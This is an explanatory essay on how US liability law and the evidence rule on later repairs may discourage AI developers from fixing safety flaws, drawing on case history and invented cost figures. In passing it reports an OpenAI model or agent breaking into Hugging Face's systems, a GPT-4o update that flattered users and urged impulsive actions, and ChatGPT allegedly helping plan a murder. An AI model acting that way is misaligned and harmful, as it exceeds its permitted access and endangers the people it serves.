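# Does fear of liability discourage AI developers from fixing safety flaws?

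## What a developer risks by fixing a flaw, and by leaving it

When a company in the United States fixes a product that has injured someone, the fix can help the injured person's lawsuit. If a company fits a guard to a machine a week after an accident, for example, the injured worker's lawyer can argue that the company could have fitted it before the accident. American courts have long feared that this argument would discourage companies from fixing hazards. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same choice about whether to fix a hazard, because they change their systems constantly and people who blame those systems for deaths, illness and crime have begun to sue.

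Leaving a hazard alone also carries a risk. *If It Ain't Broke, and You Fix It, Take Care*, a note by trial consultants at the American law firm Holland & Hart, says that a defendant who makes the repair confirms that it could have done so earlier, while one who does nothing confirms that it does not care about public safety. Which choice is riskier depends on the law and the numbers involved.

### The law in outline

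Private suits over injuries mostly rest on tort law, the rules for when one party must compensate another for harm. The usual ground is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a July 2026 complaint in which a Florida pastor alleges that OpenAI's chatbot gave him dangerous medical advice and that he put off treatment until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. To prove negligence, a plaintiff in his position has to identify something a careful developer would have done that OpenAI did not.

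Strict product liability does not depend on whether the seller was careful. Under the rule that Polinsky and Shavell (2010) quote from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, a business that sells a defective product is liable for the harm the defect causes. If a defect in a delivery robot's vision software makes it hit a pedestrian, the manufacturer may owe damages however carefully it tested the robot. It is less clear whether the rule covers chatbots. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) found few decisions on whether software counts as a product, and the most common answer was no unless the software formed part of a physical object. In an August 2026 Axios article, *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo said that courts would probably not impose strict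 liability on AI makers if they saw AI as socially useful.

A design defect is a flaw in a product's plan, rather than a mistake in making one copy of it. In California, a plaintiff can prove a design defect by showing either that the product was less safe than consumers expect or that its risks outweighed its usefulness (Goldberg and Zipursky 2010). Missing safeguards in a chatbot could fit either test. A November 2026 suit, covered in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan to kill him. It also alleges that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety.

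Failure to warn means selling a product without adequate notice of its dangers. It is unsettled whom an AI developer must warn, and about what. OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him.

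Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish reckless or deliberate conduct, so what a developer knew matters a great deal. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 allege the company failed to deal with dangers that whistleblowers and internal watchdogs had pointed out. An injured user who proved such facts could ask a jury for punitive damages.

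Plaintiffs look for that kind of proof in discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents. Lawyers try to secure the documents well before then. In July 2026 an OpenAI model or agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and on 4 August State attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI asking it to preserve everything relating to the intrusion. Few cases reach a verdict. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the vast majority of tort cases are dismissed or settled, which means ended by a payment or other agreement without a judgment. Character.AI, which runs a chatbot service, settled its litigation, according to Stan (2026) in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. Juries still influence settlements because both sides bargain over what they think a jury would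 do.

### What fixing an AI system involves

A fix is any change a developer makes to reduce a known danger. The developer can retrain the model on new examples. It can add a filter, a separate program that blocks certain requests or answers. It can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user types anything. It can also warn users, return to an earlier version (a rollback) or withdraw the system.

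OpenAI used or promised several of these fixes within days in the spring of 2025. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter its users. OpenAI conceded in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that such behaviour raises concerns about mental health. The company first changed the system prompt. Willison (2025) compares the old and new wording in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. OpenAI began rolling back the update on 28 April. By the next day the rollback had reached every free user, according to a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. OpenAI also promised changes to training and further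 guardrails.

That speed is possible because the model runs on the developer's computers and users reach it over the internet, so one central change alters the product for all of them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of users at 500 million a week, all on a single default personality. A carmaker, by contrast, has to find the cars before it can fix a bad brake. A developer that has published its model for anyone to download is worse off than the carmaker, since it cannot change the copies on other people's machines. Central updates can also spread flaws, and the flattery itself arrived in one.

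### Four ways liability can discourage a fix

Jurors may read a fix as an admission. Bernard Chao, a law professor at the University of Denver, and his student Kylie Santos tested this on more than 1,700 mock jurors, who watched short videos of invented trials and gave verdicts. In one trial, a tenant fell down a steep staircase and the landlord later added a landing. In the other, a snowboarder was hurt and the manufacturer later redesigned the board. Plaintiffs in both trials won more often when jurors heard about the later change (Chao 2019, *How Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures Matters*). Telling jurors to use the information only for a limited purpose did not remove the effect. Rule 407, the federal rule of evidence on later repairs, is meant to address this danger.

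In the snowboard trial, however, jurors awarded lower damages when they heard about the redesign. Chao, in *Rethinking Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures*, reports an average of $259,000 when they heard about it and $310,000 when they did not. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but the drop in net damages, after a deduction for the snowboarder's own carelessness, was significant. Chao suspects that a company looks less blameworthy when it improves its product. Damages showed no similar drop in the staircase trial.

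A developer usually has to investigate a flaw before fixing it, and the investigation leaves records. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites legal advice warning companies that if an engineer emails a supervisor about a possible design problem, an opposing lawyer may one day read the email to a jury. It argues that developers with no duty to document dangers have a "perverse incentive" to avoid doing so. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the same habit in cyber insurance, where companies hide forensic findings for fear of creating evidence of negligence. Developers who avoid investigating will not find the flaws they would need to fix.

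Public disclosure can prompt suits from people who would not otherwise have sued. When Bayer recalled its cholesterol drug Baycol in 2001, it faced no suits over the drug, although the label already carried a warning. Within a year it faced close to 15,000. Ben-Shahar (2005), in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, uses the episode to show how a recall works as a public "confession". But many of those plaintiffs may have had good claims and learned of them only through the recall, and Bayer recalled the drug despite the risk of suits. In the OpenAI litigation, the attorneys general cite the company's own admissions about the Hugging Face intrusion, which suggests that candour carries legal risk. But their main charges concern false claims of safety and the treatment of children, and their August letter relied on facts already public. OpenAI published its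 account of the incident about three weeks after that letter, in the same week that Alabama's attorney general served a subpoena (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

A fix can also set a standard that the developer must then keep. If a company adds a filter for talk of suicide and drops it from the next model because it annoys users, a plaintiff hurt by that model will ask why the company removed it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that AI companies that publicly commit to safety standards strengthen the case that those standards amount to reasonable care, and van der Merwe and his co-authors say that courts treat a departure from industry practice as strong evidence of negligence. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, likewise expects judges to ask whether a company used well-established safety techniques. These are legal predictions,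 and nobody has measured how much they affect developers' decisions. Judging companies by industry practice also gives a developer a reason to adopt what its competitors have already adopted, so this risk should mainly discourage companies that would be the first to adopt a fix.

### The choice as an inequality

Suppose that *m* people have already come to harm and may sue, with average damages of *L* for each who wins. If jurors hear of a fix, each plaintiff's chance of winning rises by Δ, so the fix adds Δ*mL* to what the developer can expect to pay. The fix itself costs *c*. In return it prevents *n* future injuries, each of which would have become a paid claim with probability *p*, and so it saves *npL*. Whatever the developer would have owed the first group anyway, it owes with or without the fix, and that sum drops out. For a developer that counts only money, the fix pays if

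c + ΔmL < npL

Here are two invented cases. Both take L = $2 million, Δ = 0.1 and p = 0.2.

| Invented case | Already hurt (m) | Injuries prevented (n) | Risk the fix adds (ΔmL) | Claims the fix saves (npL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw found early | 10 | 50 | 0.1 × 10 × $2 million = $2 million | 50 × 0.2 × $2 million = $20 million |
| Flaw found late | 200 | 5 | 0.1 × 200 × $2 million = $40 million | 5 × 0.2 × $2 million = $2 million |

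The developer that finds the flaw early should fix it if the work costs less than $18 million. The one that finds it late loses $38 million by fixing it, even if the work is free. If it leaves the flaw, five more people will be hurt, so if $2 million is a fair measure of each injury, the fix would prevent $10 million of harm. The developer expects to pay for only a fifth of that harm, because *p* is 0.2. A low *p* is realistic for AI. In an example from van der Merwe and colleagues, a thief uses a model to help steal someone's bank password, and the victim may never learn that a model was involved.

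The size of the awards hardly affects whether fixing the flaw pays, because *L* multiplies both sides. For a cheap fix, the comparison is between Δ*m* and *np*. With these figures, the fix pays only if the number of people already hurt is less than twice the number of injuries still to come. A large user base raises both numbers, which is one reason some judges and scholars think mass producers will fix their products anyway.

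Ben-Shahar's model reaches a similar result for recalls. He compares *V*, the value of continuing to sell, with the harm *H* that each user suffers if the product turns out to be dangerous, which has probability *q*. Only a share π of such injuries really come from the product, and without a recall only that share leads to liability. Society should want a recall when V < πqH. But Ben-Shahar assumes that after a recall every injured past user sues and wins, so the company recalls only when

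V < qH[π − α(1 − π)]

where α is the number of past sales relative to the sales still to come. The subtracted term is the price of confessing. With π at one half and α at one half, the company's threshold is half what it should be. With α at one it is zero, and the company never recalls at all. The longer a product has been on sale, the worse the problem gets. The assumption that everybody wins is extreme, and a milder one would shrink the effect without removing it.

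Chao's snowboard result suggests how fragile the late case is. If each of the 200 plaintiffs starts with an even chance of winning (another invented figure), and the fix raises that to 60 per cent but also cuts damages by the 16 per cent seen in the experiment, the expected cost of each past claim barely changes. The added risk falls from $40 million to about $0.5 million, less than the $2 million saved, so a cheap fix pays after all. One experiment with a result short of statistical significance is weak evidence, but it does show that a developer needs to know how a fix would affect damages as well as the chance of losing.

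### What the inequality leaves out

Users can leave a product that has hurt people, although, as Weil points out, a stranger harmed by someone else's chatbot cannot. Regulators can act without waiting for an injured plaintiff. Engineers and executives may also fix a dangerous flaw because they do not want to hurt anyone. Insurance partly weakens the developer's incentive to avoid damages, since the insurer pays them. The insurer could demand repairs in exchange, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers. In a catastrophe, the amount a developer stands to pay for leaving a flaw stops growing with the harm, because a company cannot pay out more than it has.

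The law can also penalize inaction. In a model by Spier, an economist at Harvard Law School, a strictly liable manufacturer makes too little effort to buy back a product it has discovered to be risky, and a duty to warn customers after the sale corrects this. Hua also finds in *Product Recall and Liability* that a company may recall products too rarely if its liability is the same whether or not it recalls them.

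Punitive damages for leaving a known flaw in place are the bluntest version of this approach. In the late case, the developer expects to pay one future claim (5 × 0.2), so the punitive award in that claim would have to reach $38 million for the developer to break even on a fix that cost nothing. Ben-Shahar doubts that courts could target such awards accurately, because they would have to establish what the company knew, when it knew it and how serious the risk looked at the time. He argues that if companies came to expect punishment after any recall, however prompt, they would recall even more slowly.

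## How courts came to keep repairs out of evidence, 1869 to today

Judges have long kept evidence of repairs from juries to protect companies that fix hazards. The idea goes back to *Hart v Lancashire and Yorkshire Railway* (1869), an English case in which a railway had improved its tracks after an accident and the other side offered the improvement as proof of carelessness. One of the judges, Baron Bramwell, called that argument "barbarous" and said that accepting it would mean calling the world foolish in the past merely because it "gets wiser as it gets older".

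American judges took longer to agree. In *Columbia and Puget Sound Railroad Company v. Hawthorne*, an 1892 U.S. Supreme Court case, a sawmill worker's lawyer cited earlier rulings that had allowed repairs as evidence. A Pennsylvania court had asked why a railway would move a track away from nearby buildings if the old position was no more dangerous. A Kansas court had treated a company's widening of a passageway as a slight admission that the old one was too small, and let jurors decide how much weight to give it. This reasoning was sensible, since people seldom repair what they believe is safe.

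Minnesota's courts also let jurors hear about repairs, but only if a repair came so soon after the accident that the accident had evidently prompted it. In *Morse v. Minneapolis & St. Louis Railway* (1883), Eva Morse sued over the death of a railway engineer whose engine had left the track, and showed the jury that the company had changed a switch she called defective. The company had made the change more than a year after the accident, when the switch was already in another place, so the evidence failed the state's test. Justice Mitchell could have ruled it inadmissible on that ground alone, but he rejected the test itself. He reasoned that the more regard people have for the lives of others, the more likely they are to add safeguards after an unexpected accident. Treating those safeguards as an admission, he wrote, "virtually holds out an inducement for continued negligence".

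California followed in 1891. James Sappenfield was driving a horse-drawn streetcar in Los Angeles when the horse came loose and dragged him over the dashboard. The car ran over him, and he lost a leg. A straight pin had fastened the harness bar to the car, and shortly after the accident the company switched to safety pins, which could not work their way out. In *Sappenfield v. Main Street & Agricultural Park Railroad*, Justice Harrison pointed out that an employer was negligent only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the pin was unsafe. The company might have learned this from the accident, and jurors might wrongly take the new pins as proof that it had known before. Sappenfield had better evidence of what the company knew. It had safety pins on four of its cars before he was hurt, and straight pins had already worked loose a few times.

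In *Hawthorne*, a fifty-pound pulley had fallen on the sawmill worker after the nut that held it on its shaft came unscrewed. The company later ran a rod through the shaft, put nuts on the end of it, and fixed planks under the pulleys. The trial judge let the jury hear about these changes, and the jury awarded the man $10,000. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment. It held that taking a precaution against future accidents was not an admission of responsibility for a past one, and that evidence of this kind would distract jurors and prejudice them against the defendant. The Court knew of only two states, Pennsylvania and Kansas, that still allowed such evidence.

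### Weak evidence or bad incentives

These opinions mix an argument about proof with one about incentives. The first is that a repair reveals little about whether the defendant was careless beforehand, and the second is that people will put off a repair that could lose them a lawsuit.

What a juror should infer from a repair depends on how often careless and careful defendants make repairs. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all defendants were careless, and that 90 per cent of the careless ones make a repair after an accident but only 60 per cent of the careful ones do. A juror who learns of a repair should then raise the probability of carelessness from 50 to 60 per cent. If Mitchell was right that careful people repair more, and the two percentages are swapped, the probability falls to 40 per cent. If everybody makes repairs, the juror learns nothing. None of the judges had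 real figures, so they were guessing at both the direction and the size of the effect.

Even on the guess least favourable to plaintiffs, the argument from proof has a limit, because courts routinely let jurors hear evidence that shifts the odds only a little. *Forma Scientific v. BioSera and the Admissibility of Evidence* (Wadsworth, 2000) reports that John Henry Wigmore, whose 1904 treatise is a standard work on American evidence law, thought judges probably could not exclude evidence of repairs on this ground alone. The argument from incentives, by contrast, justifies excluding even good evidence. A federal appeals court relied on it in *Atchison, T. & S. F. R. v. Parker* (1893), borrowing a warning from Indiana's supreme court that defendants would make repairs "under penalty" if jurors could hear about them.

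California courts argued from the beginning that admitting repairs as evidence would discourage people from making them, and they relied on this argument more as they lost confidence in the argument that repairs were irrelevant. Justice Mosk's history in *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974) separates the two arguments a little too neatly. He wrote that courts first called repairs irrelevant, with *Sappenfield* as his example, and later accepted that a repair could be relevant but kept the rule for the sake of public policy. But the *Sappenfield* opinion also warned that admitting repairs would "prevent the very conduct in employers which they should be urged to follow".

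California's legislature made the rule part of its Evidence Code in 1965. Section 1151, whose text appears in FindLaw's *California Code, Evidence Code* (2025), bars evidence of later "remedial or precautionary measures" as proof of negligence or culpable conduct. The drafters justified it by incentives. Admitting repairs, they wrote in a comment that Mosk quotes, "would substantially discourage persons from making repairs after the occurrence of an accident". (In *Ault* the court went on to hold that section 1151 does not apply to strict product liability.)

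Congress enacted *Rule 407* of the Federal Rules of Evidence in 1975, without a floor debate or a House hearing on it. In a note to the rule, the advisory committee that drafted it conceded that a repair could still suggest carelessness, so the argument that repairs are weak proof of it "alone would not support exclusion". The "more impressive" ground, the committee said, was the policy of encouraging safety, or at least not discouraging it.

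That left the rule dependent on a claim about how people behave, and the committee offered no data to support it. Victor Schwartz, a law professor, had complained in 1971 that nobody had shown that the rule produced a single repair, or that people would make fewer repairs without it. *Excluding Subsequent Design Modifications in Product Liability Litigation* (Frazier, 1987) quotes the complaint but offers no study to rebut it. A few states did not accept the rule. *The Repair Rule*, an article in the *Maine Law Review*, describes how Maine's highest court adopted a rule that let jurors hear about repairs, subject to the ordinary tests for relevant evidence. Rhode Island also chose to admit evidence of repairs.

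### What counts as a fix, and when

Rule 407 applies to any measure that "would have made an earlier injury or harm less likely to occur". The committee intended it to cover changes in company rules and the dismissal of employees, as well as repairs and safety devices. Examples in the treatise section *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined* include a fence beside a creek, a gearshift interlock on Mercedes-Benz cars, and a memorandum telling railway staff to enforce a policy on where to leave wagons near a crossing. *Limiting Limited Liability* (McQuillan, 2022) cites a case in which a federal court in Georgia applied the rule to a company's decision to stop selling a surgical sling. On that reading, nearly everything an AI developer does to correct a model would qualify, including adding a filter, rewriting the system prompt, or withdrawing the model completely.

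In *Hilliard v. A. H. Robins* (1983), a California appeals court held that section 1151 does not protect a failure to act, according to Advocate Magazine's *Getting tough evidence admitted at trial*. The plaintiff accused a manufacturer of leaving a product on the market after learning that it injured people. The manufacturer tried to use the section to exclude evidence that it had still not withdrawn the product after the plaintiff's own injury, but the court refused. A developer that knows of a flaw and leaves it alone may therefore have to explain the whole period of inaction to the jury.

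To be kept out of evidence, a fix must also come after the injury. A 1997 amendment made this explicit, and the committee added that earlier changes get no protection even if the company made them after designing or manufacturing the product. In Minnesota, too, the jury may hear about a redesign made after the plaintiff bought the product but before the accident, according to a committee comment published by the Minnesota Legislature. Frazier found that by 1987 Arizona and Idaho had instead started the protection at the date of sale, so a manufacturer there could improve its designs without creating evidence for the owners of older models.

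For AI the difference could be large. If a developer corrects a flaw in May, Rule 407 keeps the correction out as proof of fault in a suit by a user harmed in March. The rule does not keep it out if someone is harmed in June by an old copy of the model downloaded before the correction, or if the developer later removes the correction and the flaw harms someone new. A developer that fixes a flaw before anyone is hurt therefore gets less protection than one that fixes it afterwards, although it should also face fewer plaintiffs.

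Once a fix meets these conditions, the plaintiff cannot use it to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning or instruction. The last two were added in 1997, after federal courts had disagreed for two decades about whether the rule applied to strict product liability. For example, if OpenAI had added a medical warning to ChatGPT after the Florida pastor's embolism, his lawyer could not use it in a federal trial to prove that the company should have warned him.

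### How a fix can still reach the jury

A judge may admit the same fix for another purpose, such as showing who controlled the hazard. In a Massachusetts case that the Supreme Court discussed in *Hawthorne*, the owners of a platform blamed their tenants for its condition, and the court let jurors hear that the owners had repaired it after the accident. The same issue could arise in an AI case if a company that builds a chatbot on another company's model denies controlling the chatbot's answers. That denial would be hard to defend if the company then changed those answers overnight.

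Feasibility is the more dangerous exception for a developer. Lawyers were testing it by 1895, in *Cincinnati, H. & D. R. v. Van Horne*. The railway had put a block of wood between two rails after an accident. The plaintiff's counsel said he was using this evidence only to show that the railway could block the gap without interfering with its trains, not to prove negligence. Rule 407 allows this kind of proof if the defendant disputes that the precaution was possible. The committee illustrated this with a case against Boeing, in which the plaintiff blamed a plane crash on an alternator shaft and the court admitted a later redesign to show that a safer design was feasible.

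The defendant can close this exception by conceding that the fix was feasible. The committee wrote in its note that the judge must exclude evidence of the fix unless there is a genuine dispute, and that the other party can lay the groundwork for exclusion "by making an admission". If a developer formally agrees, for instance, that it could have installed its new suicide filter in March, the plaintiff has nothing left to prove about feasibility. The developer can still argue that a careful company would not have seen the need for the filter in March, or that the filter blocked too many harmless conversations to be worth having.

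A developer that makes this concession admits that a workable alternative existed, which is one of the things that negligence and design-defect claims usually depend on. The developer loses almost nothing by admitting this about a system prompt it rewrote in an afternoon, since no jury would believe the change was impossible. But if a safeguard needed a year of research, the developer may prefer to argue that nobody could have built it sooner, and accept that jurors will hear that it was eventually built.

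Even after a defendant concedes a point, a careless witness can make a later fix admissible. Impeachment, which means attacking a witness's credibility, does not require the defendant to dispute any particular point. *FRE 407 Subsequent Remedial Measures* (2026), from the study site Crushendo, gives the example of a shop manager who testifies that non-slip mats were not feasible. The plaintiff may then confront him with the mats the shop later installed. The exception is harder to apply when an engineer testifies only that a chatbot was safe. If a later filter counts as contradicting that testimony, courts could admit almost any fix, because almost every defendant claims its product was safe. A 2026 evidence casebook on the H2O platform calls the impeachment exception "confusing" in its introduction to *Subsequent Remedial Measures and the Problem of Impeachment*.

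Under Rule 403, judges can exclude evidence of a fix if the danger of prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its usefulness. They can also tell jurors to consider the fix only for its permitted purpose, but that instruction did not remove the effect on Chao's mock jurors. Chao suggests that a company might want to bring up its own fix to look like a good citizen when fault is clear and the main dispute is over damages.

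### Discovery, reports and public statements

Rule 407 restricts the evidence jurors hear, but it does not stop a plaintiff's lawyers from requesting records of a repair in pretrial discovery. The federal rules for civil lawsuits allow discovery of relevant information even if it would be inadmissible at trial, unless a privilege or some other limit applies. The lawyers can ask for the old and new system prompts, the tests that compared them, and the messages in which engineers discussed the change. If the messages show that somebody raised the flaw months before the injury, Rule 407 does not exclude that warning, because it is not a subsequent measure. A developer deciding whether to make a fix therefore has to consider what its lawyers will hand over as well as what a jury will see.

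Investigations get less protection than repairs. In 1989 a federal appeals court held that a comprehensive report on a plane crash in Bali, dated one day after the crash, was not a remedial measure. McQuillan attributes the ruling to the lack of a causal connection between the report and the crash. A simpler reason, suggested by the wording of Rule 407, is that a report does not make an accident less likely until somebody acts on it. If an AI developer writes a memorandum that explains why its chatbot encouraged a delusion and orders a new filter, the order looks like a remedial measure, much as the railway memorandum did, but the jury may see the explanation. This is awkward for a rule meant to encourage fixes, since a fix usually starts with an investigation.

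Public statements raise the same difficulty. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that its GPT-4o update had validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger, and announced that it was rolling the update back. Courts generally let a plaintiff use a company's own words against it. Someone who blamed an injury on the update could offer OpenAI's description of the behaviour as evidence, while OpenAI could invoke Rule 407 to keep out the announcement of the rollback. A judge might have to admit one part of such a post and exclude another. Companies can reduce the risk by announcing a change and saying little about why they made it, but this leaves users and researchers less informed.

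### Must the fix respond to the injury?

Courts disagree about whether Rule 407 excludes evidence of fixes made for reasons unrelated to the plaintiff's injury. After Denise Chlopek had toe surgery, her doctor prescribed a cooling device, which she wore continuously for several weeks. It damaged the tissue, and surgeons had to amputate nearly the whole toe. The manufacturer, Breg, later changed the label to warn against more than twelve hours of continuous use a day. Chlopek argued that the new label was not a remedial measure, because neither safety concerns nor her injury had prompted it. In *Chlopek v. Federal Insurance Co.* (2007), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Chicago, called the motive "irrelevant" because Rule 407 requires only that the change would have made the injury less likely, as the new label would have.

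A federal trial judge in Ohio, Edmund Sargus, took the opposite view in *In re Davol* (2021). Steven Johns blamed his injuries on a hernia mesh made by Davol and C. R. Bard, and his was the first test trial in litigation with more than 16,000 plaintiffs. He wanted jurors to hear about the companies' response to a 2017 audit by the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, and about a study they had begun because of new European rules. Sargus held that Rule 407 covers a measure only if it has some causal connection with the event that caused the injury. Without that requirement, he reasoned, a company could claim protection for a change it made ten years later for unrelated reasons.

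McQuillan thinks Sargus was right. She argues that Rule 407 exists to stop lawsuits from deterring repairs, and that a measure can hardly be "remedial" if it does not respond to the harm. A 1942 draft code supports her, since it protected precautions taken "to prevent the repetition of a previous harm" or a similar one. She also objects that the present split encourages both sides to choose whichever court suits them. Under her proposal, judges could still exclude a measure as irrelevant or prejudicial, as Sargus did with the audit. But he admitted the study to show that the companies could have run long-term tests before Johns's first operation.

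The first reply is that the text of Rule 407 does not mention motive. Motive is also difficult to prove. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion of a revised aircraft manual in 1989 and observed that usually nobody knows why a company makes a change. The court has not been consistent, however, and in 2006 it admitted evidence of a mere product improvement. The incentive argument does not clearly favour McQuillan either. A company that has never heard of an injury cannot fear a lawsuit over it, but a large manufacturer knows that somebody may be suing, or about to sue, over almost any product it improves. If the improvement could help those plaintiffs, the deterrent is the same whatever prompted the change.

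*Davol* is also weak support for a general requirement. It is one trial judge's ruling, which does not bind other courts, and Sargus might have admitted the study without the requirement because a study, like the Bali report, does not by itself make anyone safer. Another oddity appears when *Davol* is compared with the older Minnesota test in *Morse*. There the plaintiff could use a repair only if the accident had prompted it, because otherwise it was an "ordinary betterment" and not an admission of fault. Under *Davol*, an ordinary betterment is the kind of change that loses its protection, although it is the weakest evidence of fault. Whether such a change is admitted then depends largely on how firmly judges apply the tests for relevance and prejudice.

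AI developers routinely improve their products. Suppose a company replaces the model behind its chatbot, and the new model responds better to talk of suicide only because it is more capable overall. A plaintiff whose relative died after talking to the old model wants jurors to compare the two. Under *Chlopek*, the plaintiff cannot use the replacement to prove fault if the judge accepts that the new model would have made the death less likely. Under *Davol*, the company would have to connect the replacement to that death or similar ones, and a general upgrade probably would not be protected. A filter that the company added in response to the death should be protected under either reading.

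Developers could respond to *Davol* by recording which complaints led to which changes. That would help them claim Rule 407's protection, but later plaintiffs could use the same records to show when the company learned of the danger. It is also unclear how closely a fix must be tied to the plaintiff's injury. Sargus wrote of the event that injured the plaintiff and stressed that Johns's own injury had not triggered the companies' actions. If judges take that literally, a developer that fixes a flaw after ten complaints will have no Rule 407 protection against an eleventh user who was hurt before the fix but never complained.

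## Would a mass producer leave a flaw unfixed? The dispute since 1974

On 8 November 1964, Darrell Ault was a passenger in a Scout, an off-road vehicle made by International Harvester, when it went over the edge of a canyon road near Mojave, California, and fell 500 feet. The road was dry and 20 feet wide, and the Scout had been travelling at 10 to 15 miles an hour. Ault survived with serious injuries, but neither he nor the driver could remember the accident, so his lawsuit depended on a broken gear box.

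Harvester had made the gear box from the alloy aluminum 380. Ault's lawyers argued that the metal had weakened with use and broken on the road, which sent the Scout out of control. The company replied that the gear box broke when the vehicle hit the canyon floor, and blamed the driver or a collapse of the roadway for the accident. The first jury could not agree. At the second trial, Ault's lawyers kept reminding jurors that in 1967, three years after the accident, Harvester had started making the gear box from malleable iron. The jury awarded Ault $700,000.

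Harvester appealed, arguing that section 1151 of California's Evidence Code should have kept the iron gear box out of the trial. In 1974 six of the seven justices of the state's Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Mosk first pointed out that the section bars evidence of a later fix only as proof of "negligence or culpable conduct", and a plaintiff who relies on strict product liability has to prove neither. Harvester argued that anyone who sells a defective product is morally culpable, but Mosk thought the legislature would have chosen a different phrase if it had meant that.

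Mosk accepted that a landowner might put off mending unstable stairs if someone who had already fallen on them could use the repair as evidence. But he thought it "manifestly unrealistic" to expect the same of a company that makes tens of thousands of units. By leaving a flaw unfixed, such a company would risk "innumerable additional lawsuits" and its public image to keep one piece of evidence out of a trial over an earlier injury. If Mosk was right, excluding the evidence does not lead mass producers to make extra repairs and only helps them avoid paying damages.

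Mosk took much of this from a 1972 note in the *Duke Law Journal*. The note added that consumer groups, federal agencies and the press also push companies to fix their products, and that letting jurors hear about fixes might even make products safer, because a company that expects to lose more cases has more reason to be careful. Mosk gave no figures for any of this, and the facts of the case don't test his prediction. Harvester changed the metal two years after California enacted section 1151 and seven years before the court held that the section did not apply. If its managers thought about the law at all, they may have assumed it protected them.

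### Clark's dissent

Justice Clark, the only dissenter, read "culpable" to include any breach of a legal duty, and a manufacturer has a legal duty not to sell defective products. He also thought a redesign was even weaker evidence than a repair, because companies change products to cut costs or attract buyers, and carmakers make hundreds of changes to a new model each year. A jury that hears about only one of them may treat it as a confession. Clark believed this had happened to Harvester, because the evidence on the cause of the crash was closely balanced and the first jury had failed to reach a verdict. (Two juries can disagree for other reasons.) He added that Ault did not need the evidence to show that iron was practical, since Ault had already shown that Harvester fitted iron gear boxes to some vehicles before the accident.

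Clark argued in a footnote that section 1151 could not do much to encourage repairs, because a company considering a change cannot know whether a judge will later admit evidence of it under one of the exceptions. He valued the rule for keeping weak evidence away from jurors. So nobody on the court argued that the rule led mass producers to fix flaws.

That concern applies strongly to AI. A developer may change its model, filters and system prompt many times a year, for reasons that include speed, cost and tone. A plaintiff's lawyer who obtains the full list of changes in discovery can pick the one that looks most like an admission.

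### The federal courts and the 1997 amendment

Rule 407, as Congress enacted it in 1975, barred the use of fixes to prove "negligence or culpable conduct", the same phrase Mosk had interpreted a few weeks earlier. The Eighth Circuit followed his reasoning and let jurors hear about fixes in strict liability cases. In 1980 the Fourth Circuit refused to, because it saw no reason why a policy of encouraging repairs should depend on the legal theory in the plaintiff's complaint.

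The Fifth Circuit joined the Fourth in *Grenada Steel Industries, Inc. v. Alabama Oxygen Company, Inc.* (1983). After a fire and an explosion damaged a plant in 1977, the owner and its insurer, which had paid out about $609,000, blamed a leaking valve on an acetylene cylinder. They wanted to tell the jury that the valve's manufacturer and a competitor, Rego, had each later made a valve with a different design. The trial judge excluded both facts, and the jury found for the defendants.

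Judge Rubin, who wrote the opinion upholding that result, conceded that there was no evidence either way on whether admitting evidence of such changes would deter manufacturers from making them. He wrote that theories about why companies alter their products came from "such dubious experts as judges, lawyers, and law professors". He therefore relied mainly on Clark's kind of argument, that a company may change a design because it has found a better one or because it planned the change before the accident, and that the jury should consider whether the product was defective when the company sold it.

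Evidence of a competitor's fix does not penalize the company that made the fix, so the reason for Rule 407 does not apply to the Rego valve. Rubin excluded the valve anyway, because Rego had developed it years after the one at the plant was manufactured, and it showed little about whether the older design was reasonably safe. This limit on Rule 407 could matter to AI developers, who watch one another closely. If one company introduces a filter for talk of suicide, a plaintiff can try to use the filter as evidence against a rival that had none. The rival's best answer would be that the filter did not exist when its own chatbot caused the harm.

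A more direct reply to Mosk came in *Flaminio v. Honda Motor Co.* (1984), a motorcyclist's suit that McQuillan lists among the decisions applying Rule 407 to strict liability. Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit pointed out that because accidents are rare, the chance of another one may be much smaller than the chance that the person already hurt will sue and use any later safety measure to win. Mosk had weighed one actual lawsuit against innumerable others that were only possible.

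Most of the federal appeals courts that considered the question agreed with Posner. The Eighth and Tenth Circuits disagreed until the 1997 amendment, which barred using a later fix to prove a defect in a product or its design. The amendment settled the matter for federal courts, but nobody had yet found out whether Mosk or Posner was right about how manufacturers behave.

### Where jurors can still hear about a fix

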